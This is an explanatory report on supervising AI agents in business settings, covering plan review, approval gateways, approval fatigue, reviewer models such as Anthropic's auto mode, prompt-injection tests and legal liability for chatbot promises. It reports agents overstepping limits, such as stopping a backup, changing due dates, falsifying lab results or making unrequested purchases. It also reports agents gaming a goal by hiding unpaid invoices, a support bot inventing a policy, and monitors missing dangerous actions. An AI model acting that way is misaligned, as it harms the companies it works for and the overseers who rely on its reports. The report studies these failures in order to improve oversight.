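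Softer wording made only a modest difference. Each scenario had one version that demanded the result and another that described it as important. In 473 pairs of runs, agents broke a constraint 159 times with the demand and 139 times with the softer wording. Changing "clear all overdue invoices by Friday" to "it would help to have these cleared by Friday" might prevent some failures, but probably not most of them.

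A company also can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one job will do so on the next. When models prepared data for a journal submission, 66.7 per cent of runs involved violations, compared with 4.5 per cent when they did nearly the same work for a grant renewal. Newer versions weren't always better. The violation rate rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its percentages as rates of real incidents. AI models scored the runs, without human verification. The scenarios also have no manager who sees the agent's plan before it acts. In the clinical trial, a reviewer could have struck out a line such as "correct laboratory results for patients 31 to 55" if the plan had included it. But a plan that said only "screen the patients and invite those who qualify" would have given the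 reviewer nothing to strike out. The agent made its decision after the screening script returned 30 names.

### How a reviewed plan becomes a limit

Plan review should begin after the agent has read the relevant records but before it has changed any. The agent then drafts the steps it intends to take, the effect it expects from each step and the assumptions behind the plan. The draft should list the assumptions separately, because an agent that follows its goal too literally goes wrong by assuming something the manager would not.

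The reviewer then edits the draft plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Users can rewrite the plan before the agent starts, take control of the browser while it works, and approve irreversible actions. For example, someone who wants museum tickets can tell the agent to use the museums' own websites instead of resellers. But if the museum is closed on the chosen day, the user has to find that out before she can correct the mistake.

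Approval then needs to apply to an exact action. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a method for agents that manage a company's servers. All requests go through a gateway, software that can hold a request until someone approves it. The gateway shows the approver who asked for the action, the reason, the precise details and a preview of what would change. It ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and the request's details. If the agent later changes a payment from $4,200 to $4,300, or alters one digit of the account number, the code no longer matches and the approval does not apply. The approval also expires, which prevents the agent from reusing it.

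A plan in ordinary language can't be bound so directly, because a line like "Pay the invoices that match" contains no amounts or account numbers to hash. The harness would first have to turn the line into a list of specific payments, and the manager would have to approve that list as well as the plan. When a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, she could approve a maximum total and a set of permitted suppliers, or wait to approve the step until its details are available.

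Finally, if the agent requests a change that isn't on the approved list, the harness should block the change and send the manager a revised plan with the difference marked. Podala Narasimha proposes the gateway as a design but reports no measurements of how well it works. The design can establish that a payment is the one the manager approved, but he acknowledges that a permitted action may still be unwise.

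### A plan for sixty overdue invoices

On Monday morning, the finance manager at the pump manufacturer tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The list contains 60 invoices totalling $212,000. After comparing them with the orders and delivery notes, the agent submits this plan:

| Step | Assumption | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay the 44 invoices that match their orders and delivery notes | A match means that the company owes the money | $151,000 leaves the bank, and 44 invoices leave the list |
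| 2. Email a payment notice to each of those suppliers | The contact details on file are current | Suppliers stop sending reminders |
| 3. Correct the due dates of the other 16 invoices | An invoice with an open question is not yet due | 16 invoices leave the list without payment |
| 4. Send the updated list to the finance manager | An empty list completes the task | No overdue invoices by Friday |

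The manager should catch step 3 because its expected effect is that 16 unpaid invoices disappear from the list, although the word "correct" makes it sound like routine maintenance. She deletes the step and asks the agent to note what is missing from each of those invoices.

She should also change step 4. If an empty list still counts as completing the task, the agent has a reason to find another way to empty it. For example, it could mark the 16 invoices as "disputed", since the overdue report leaves out disputed invoices. So she writes that some invoices can remain overdue on Friday if the agent explains why. This edit will probably prevent more trouble than the deletion because it corrects the goal.

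The harness now turns step 1 into a list of 44 exact payments. One bearings supplier appears twice, for $3,800 each time. The supplier had resent its unpaid invoice under a new number, and both copies match the same order and delivery note. The plan didn't show the duplicate, but a careful reader of the payment list could notice it. The manager removes one payment and approves the other 43. The approval expires on Friday at noon.

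On Wednesday, another supplier offers to waive a late fee if the manufacturer also pays next month's invoice now. The agent rates the offer as a good deal and requests the extra payment. Because the payment isn't on the approved list, the harness holds it and sends it to the manager for approval. If she had approved only the general instruction to pay matching invoices, the payment might have gone through.

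Neither the plan nor the list reveals the problem with a $6,400 invoice for gaskets. The order, delivery note and invoice all agree, but the gaskets leak. The purchasing manager has told the supplier by phone that the company will pay only when replacements arrive, and the finance manager doesn't know about the call. The agent pays as instructed, and the company loses its best means of getting the gaskets replaced.

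An experienced clerk might have heard informally about the leaking gaskets. The agent assumes that a match means the company owes the money, which is true for nearly every invoice, and reading that assumption wouldn't alert a reviewer who hadn't heard of the dispute. The manufacturer could also ask the purchasing manager to check the list. That would probably catch the gasket problem, but it would take a second person's time for every batch.

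### What people miss when they review an agent's work

The example depends on the finance manager reading closely enough to question a word like "correct". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check agents, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI.

Participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant part of a page. A plan to find all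 the appetisers with tuna would have looked right to a reviewer, because the mistake came when the agent carried it out.

These error counts can't show how much plan editing helped, because they combine mistakes in the plan, mistakes in carrying it out and mistakes the participant overlooked. They do show that many errors remained even when participants could edit the plan.

In the next study, the researchers gave 12 people finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answers were correct. The researchers tested three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with a summary written as a specification, which they also liked best. The summary built around citations ranked second on both measures, and a flowchart of the agent's process ranked last. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified their decision by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

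This is a concern for plan review, because a plan describes a process. If the agent follows sensible steps but makes an error in one of them, the manager may believe the result is right because the steps are sensible. But participants also felt lost when a summary left out the process altogether, so simply hiding it isn't the answer.

The last study tested a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the table in the invoice example. The researchers measured differences using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

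Participants found errors faster with the new interface (*g* = −0.65 for time), but the researchers did not consider the gain in accuracy meaningful (*g* = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. But the manufacturer has little reason to expect a column of assumptions to help its finance manager catch more errors, and the column might make her more certain when she is wrong.

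All three studies used web tasks, and two of them tested the review of completed work. The paper also cites more direct evidence on plans from He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning did not help them trust an agent appropriately, by accepting its correct work and rejecting its mistakes.

Interviews with software developers give some indication of what happens outside the laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents professionally, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the results. Experienced users therefore already review plans without a rule that requires it.

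Some of the same developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. An approved plan could serve as a similar shortcut. The finance manager might see on Friday that the agent completed every step and conclude that the invoices were properly paid. The interviews don't establish that people treat plans this way, but the participants who trusted a "reasonable" process came close.

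### Confident reviewers and silent errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work to count how many of them participants caught. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the other two, it contained a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

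Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code they handed over at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so asking a reviewer whether she is sure would reveal very little about whether she had fixed it.

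In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Three quarters of participants fixed this defect, but only 8 per cent fixed the one in the hardest task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

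Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. In 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed another two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, came when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

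A finance manager could make the same mistake by asking the agent whether its plan is safe and treating a reassuring answer as a check. Asking "Which invoices will leave the list without payment?" would be more useful, because the answer would expose step 3.

Participants did better when they had more programming knowledge or spent more time on a task. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Their success rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their results. Dissanayake and colleagues note that practice and differences between tasks may explain part of this improvement.

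Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a company's reviewers may be most careful just after an agent has visibly failed, and much less careful after a few good plans.

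These participants reviewed finished code, which they could run and test. The finance manager can't run a plan, but she has only four lines to read, and she knows what she meant by the instruction. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Why rejecting a plan is different from catching an error

The most encouraging figures for plan review come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to take a single action.

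But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. Suppose the finance manager reviews 100 plans, ten of which contain a harmful step, and rejects 39. Those 39 could include all ten harmful plans or none of them, and her rejection rate would be the same. To work out what share she caught, somebody has to know which plans were harmful, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a count of harmful plans.

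The same uncertainty applies to the 3 per cent rejection rate. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a user who rejects three could be catching every dangerous one. Anthropic has evidence that users don't catch every dangerous request, from an experiment in which it planted a dangerous command among the prompts. It has published no equivalent experiment for plans.

People also have more reasons to reject a plan than an approval prompt. A plan contains many choices, and a developer may reject it because she dislikes one of them, prefers a different method, or realises on reading it that her own request was unclear. She loses little by rejecting it, since the agent hasn't started work. An approval prompt usually arrives in the middle of a task and concerns one small action, so she has less to disagree with and more to lose by stopping.

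Some of these rejections still help against literal goal pursuit. A developer who rejects a plan because "that isn't what I meant" is correcting the agent's reading of her goal, even if the plan would have done no harm. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their participants' idea of a correct result often changed as they worked with the agent. A plan gives people an early chance to discover what they want. But someone who is busy deciding what she wants may not notice that due dates are about to change.

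### What still gets through, and how to measure it

If the manufacturer's system works as designed, the harness allows only the 43 payments on the approved list, and the approval expires on Friday. The agent can't add a supplier, change an amount or move a due date. But the list may still include payments that the company had a reason to withhold. The maximum exposure is $147,200, the original $151,000 less the duplicate, although the company probably owes most of that money. If the manager had approved only the words "pay the invoices that match", the exposure would have no fixed limit, because more invoices could become overdue during the week.

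Human error is part of this gap, because the design relies on an ordinary manager with other work to do. A short plan is easy to read but leaves out the duplicate bearings payment. A complete list includes it, but reading 44 payments line by line is almost as tiring as approving each action separately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same problem with their logs, which were too detailed for people to read comfortably when they included enough to expose the errors.

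A second model can help narrow the gap by watching for important choices that the agent makes after approval. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could do this in software projects. Some of the cases come from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as writing a clean-up routine that risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The researchers removed the objection and asked the monitoring model to find the choice that needed the user's attention. Models generally did better when the researchers first organised the evidence by the agent's behaviour than when the models read the original material. A monitor like this might point out that the agent treated every matching invoice as payable, but it could not take account of a telephone call that nobody recorded.

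Sun and colleagues also used a method that would suit a proper test of plan review. They deleted certain conditions from complete task documents, so they knew exactly what each document left out. An experimenter could do the same with instructions for invoice agents, for example by deleting "do not pay for goods in dispute" or "do not change due dates to meet the target". The agents would then draft plans from the incomplete instructions, and people who approve invoices as part of their job would review the plans.

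Most of the plans should be sound, with perhaps one in 20 harmful, because reviewers who expect a trap each time will read more carefully than they do at work. Some of the harmful plans would state the bad step openly, as in step 3. In others, the harm would be visible only in the list of exact payments, as with the duplicate invoice, or would arise only after approval. One group of reviewers would see only the plan, a second would see the plan and the full list, and a third would approve each payment separately. The experimenter would count the harmful actions that went through and the sound plans that reviewers rejected, and measure the time reviewers spent.

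The experiment would need only about 100 reviewers per group, each judging one harmful plan of a given kind, to have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catching 40 per cent of the plans and catching 60 per cent. The studies with 12 participants were too small to detect that difference reliably.

If reviewers caught most of the openly stated steps, plan review should remain the main control on misread goals, and companies could use payment rules and later checks for the harm that plans don't show. If they missed those steps as often as the programmers missed silent defects, the 39 per cent would mostly measure people's preferences. The manufacturer would then do better to block changes to due dates in the accounting system than to rely on the finance manager to spot them.

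## Should people or a second model approve each action?

A plan covers only the steps an agent expects to take. An approved plan for the agent that stopped the nightly backup would have included "submit the payment file" but not "stop the backup", because the agent decided to stop the backup only after the accounting system rejected the file. An approval prompt can catch a step like this, since the harness holds the tool call until a person approves it.

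A person reviewing an action can do more than approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two arrangements in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. With "user confirmation", the person accepts or refuses the action. With "return of control", the person can also change its details or add information before it goes ahead. For example, if an agent proposes paying for 100 bearings but only 80 arrived, a clerk could reduce the payment to cover the 80.

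### Why people stop reading the requests

Someone who works with an agent wants to finish her own task, but she also has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt so that the agent can carry on, and gradually stop paying attention to them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, a share that had risen to 97 per cent by August.

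Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had approved everything in advance, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some cases involved both.) The same could happen in an office. A clerk asked to approve "Run month_end.py" would have nothing to check, but she could spot the likely problem if the prompt read "Pay Hartmann Seals $18,000 into an account first used today".

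Many users avoid the prompts. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched off checks or silenced shell prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of staff let through every command beginning with "python".

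If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe, because trivial requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that they read requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Anthropic has tested a similar idea.

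### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its reviewer model on the same commands.

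The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the reviewer model caught 937 (89 per cent). The model blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the model allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining figures:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

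A second check by a person would have added very little here. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the model allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. A person who saw fewer prompts might catch more.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even at the start.

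Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where the reviewer model replaces the approval prompts, the share was 2.4 per cent.

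These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, which also depends on how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. Anthropic doesn't give those rates. If the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Users or their companies also chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

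### Would a manager do better than the testers?

Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the commands. The testers also had less reason to read each prompt than a developer whose own database was at stake. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones, but it doesn't show how a purchasing manager would treat four large payment requests a week, each with the supplier, amount and reason set out.

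People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day had 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. When a model allowed 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 to people, including all the overreach, they blocked 53.9 per cent. Fewer prompts therefore brought no visible improvement, though even 18 is far below the 50 at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

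Among participants who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Only 32 per cent let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because people can welcome help they didn't ask for. If the airport call is excluded, this group blocked about two thirds of the overreach.

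The study has weaknesses as a guide to office work. No real money was at stake, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. In an office where nearly every request is legitimate, people would probably be less alert.

Yan also tested rules that people set in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent of overreach, less than either of the other groups, yet they felt just as much in control. Yan warns that the groups' procedures differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the lower rate. Still, a company that sets a permission to "ask" only postpones the decision,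 and the person asked may approve the action carelessly.

### How often a reviewer model is wrong

Anthropic's auto mode lets agents read files and do some routine work without review, and sends most other actions to a reviewer model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower one reassesses it and makes the final decision.

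A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or block an ordinary one. In results from March 2026, Anthropic reported that the full system blocked about 40, or 0.4 per cent, of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It missed about nine, or 17 per cent, of 52 real actions in which an agent had been overeager. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary calls. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid frequent interruptions.

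In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The invoice agent's reviewer would make a similar mistake if it treated "sort out the Hartmann account" as permission to change Hartmann's bank details.

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off their prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which first announced the feature, also recommended using it in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default on every plan, so people who want to review each request have to opt out.

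Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so a person would have been interrupted 3 times instead of 720. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial examples of overeager behaviour, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee security. In its documentation, OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same whoever reviews the requests.

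### What outside tests found

The worst result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the safe ones. Some actions never went to the reviewer. Among those the reviewer checked, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones.

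Ji and colleagues tested only one model, in April 2026. They stress that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed every task to make the limits of permission unclear. But office instructions are often unclear in the same way. "Cancel the old Hartmann orders" could refer to Hartmann Seals or Hartmann Steel, and a reviewer that sees only the instruction and the proposed cancellation may not be able to tell which.

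*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often whole tasks ended in harm. Across 682 coding tasks, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval at all. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0 per cent compared with 57.4 per cent without approval. The researchers used a different reviewer model from Anthropic's, and the run without approval used a different harness, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the product customers use.

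The text of a command doesn't always reveal its effect. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Wu and colleagues therefore built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated environment, then judges a short report of what changed. With this reviewer, harm fell to 6.7 per cent. A preview like the one in Podala Narasimha's gateway could also help a human approver see what a command would do.

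Anthropic also commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test the agent with prompt injections. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without the reviewer was only 0.09 per cent, so most of this resistance came from the models themselves. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that it missed 11 per cent of the commands in the August experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

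### Misses and false alarms in 10,000 tool calls

Suppose an office's agents make 10,000 tool calls a week. The share of dangerous calls is an assumption, so the table below shows three rates. It uses Anthropic's March error rates for the reviewer model and the August result for people.

| Assumed rate of dangerous calls | Dangerous calls a week | Model misses | People miss | Ordinary calls the model blocks |
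|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 86 | 40 |

At the middle rate, the model would miss about 88 dangerous calls a year and people would miss nearly 450. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, so people would need about 22 hours a week to make 10,000 weekly decisions. If only 720 calls a week needed approval, as in OpenAI's sample, they would need about an hour and a half.

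The reviewing model raises about 40 false alarms a week, however common dangerous calls are. At the middle rate, it blocks about 48 calls a week, of which roughly 8 are dangerous, so an employee who checks them will find a real problem about one time in six. At the lowest rate, she will find one about one time in 50. She may then assume the model is always wrong and start overriding it without looking, which is another form of approval fatigue.

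All these error rates come from coding, so they may not hold for invoices. On present evidence, though, the manufacturer has little reason to ask a clerk to approve thousands of routine actions. A reviewer model should check those, and the manager should approve only the few that could do serious damage, such as large payments and changes to bank details. Each request for the manager's approval should state in plain words what the action would do.

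### What still gets through

If the manufacturer follows this advice and the purchasing manager approves every payment above $10,000, the reviewer model will still miss some smaller payments that it should have blocked. No single miss can cost more than $10,000, but nothing limits how many there are. The reviewer's error rate gives only an average, not the maximum that an enforced cap would set. The misses may also cluster, because a reviewer that misjudges one situation will probably misjudge it again. If it wrongly accepts a reason for paying one invoice early, it may accept the same reason for thirty more.

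Like the finance manager with the leaking gaskets, the purchasing manager may approve a large payment without knowing a fact that would have made her refuse it.

Checking a random sample of the calls the reviewer approved would be a slow way to measure this gap. At the middle rate in the table, an auditor would find, on average, one dangerous call in nearly 6,000 approved calls. Planting harmless test requests among the real ones would be quicker.

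A fair comparison between people and models would also use planted requests. It would test people who approve payments for a living, working on their own companies' accounts. An outside organisation would run the test and randomly assign each office to human approval, a reviewer model, or a model with human approval for large payments. Every office would receive the same planted requests, including legitimate ones that look suspicious, to count false alarms by people as well as models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm figure for its testers.

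The experiment should also vary the number of prompts separately from their wording. Anthropic's testers read shell commands, sometimes dozens in a session, and caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Yan's participants read 18 plain descriptions and blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the number of prompts from that of the wording. If the number matters more, the manufacturer should raise the threshold for approval, even though more payments would then go through without a manager seeing them. If the wording matters more, it could keep the threshold low and rewrite the prompts.

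## Can authority to commit a company be written as a budget?

A purchasing manager who approves every payment above $10,000 may never see a software contract that costs $450 a month, even though the company owes the full contract amount as soon as its agent accepts. A payment moves money, usually to settle a debt that an earlier commitment created. A commitment can also give something away, and it may involve no payment at all.

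The pump manufacturer's agent could commit the company by email, without using the payment system. It could renew a contract, promise a refund, or accept a supplier's terms that include an easily missed minimum order. It could tell a customer that a pump will arrive on 12 May, when the contract sets a penalty for each day of delay. If it offers 5 per cent off a $30,000 order, the company loses $1,500, and no payment record shows the loss.

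A commitment budget tries to limit all of this. It can fail if the company cannot express what the agent may promise as amounts and rules, or if a supplier who was not told about the rules can hold the company to a deal that broke them.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

The law has long had rules for people who make agreements on someone else's behalf. In law, such a person is an agent, and the person or company they act for is the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares these rules with the way AI agents work.

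Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent to do. No instruction covers everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent is probably acting within her authority when she picks the courier. Spending $150 would exceed her authority, and she might have to pay the extra $50 herself.

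That threat gives a human agent a reason to respect the limit. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the company or whoever dealt with the agent bears the $50.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider can reasonably believe because of something the principal has done. Suppose a manufacturer lets a buyer place orders from a company email address for years, then privately tells him to stop at $2,000. If he orders $6,000 of castings from a foundry, he exceeds his actual authority, but the foundry can't know that, and the order will probably bind the manufacturer anyway. For the same reason, a private cap on an AI agent is a poor defence, at least against a supplier who deals with the agent every week.

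Software isn't strictly a legal agent, because it can't agree to act for anyone. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), an analysis by the law firm McDermott, treats a chatbot as an instrument through which a company makes contracts, like a vending machine or a parking meter. It borrows an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, about a dog that fetches beer for its owner. When the dog starts making trips the owner never authorised, the owner still has to pay. McDermott's test is whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised the chatbot to make deals, which is close to the test for apparent authority.

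Proving that a chatbot had no authority does not protect a company from every claim. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other possible claims, including misrepresentation and estoppel, a rule that can stop a company from going back on a statement someone relied on. The strength of such a claim depends partly on how the company presents the chatbot. A customer has little reason to rely on a public page that gives office hours for anything beyond those hours, but she has more reason to rely on a chatbot that addresses her by name inside her own account.

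The manufacturer can reduce the problem by telling suppliers about the limit. Its terms could state that only a numbered purchase order binds the company and that emails from the purchasing agent do not. This should weaken a supplier's claim that it relied on an email. The terms would probably help less if the company regularly honoured such emails, or if it discovered an unauthorised contract and kept using the service.

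### What courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

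Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was available elsewhere on the site. The chatbot's answer had linked to that policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A spending limit in a company's internal settings is less visible to customers than that policy was, so it is unlikely to protect the company from commitments its agent makes.

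But the tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, finding that the airline had carelessly given misleading information and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and it did not discuss apparent authority. The damages were $650.88, the difference between the price paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Financially, Air Canada ended up roughly where it would have been if it had honoured the chatbot's answer.

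The decision also leaves open whether a clear written term would have changed the result, because Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them. Small-claims rulings carry limited weight elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, find the reasoning persuasive for South Africa, but note that it isn't binding there and that no reported South African case has tested the point.

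An AI agent can also announce a policy that its company never chose. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device, a policy the bot had invented. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the story had already spread on Reddit and Hacker News when Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote that Cursor had "no such policy". The false statement involved no payment or discount, so a limit on amounts would not have stopped it. A rule about kinds of statement might have, such as one that let the bot quote published policies but not announce new ones.

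PYMNTS concludes that courts now agree that a company is responsible for what its model tells people, but later rulings are less uniform. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for summaries above its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. The ruling is consistent with *Moffatt*, but it concerns false claims about other businesses, not promises to a customer.

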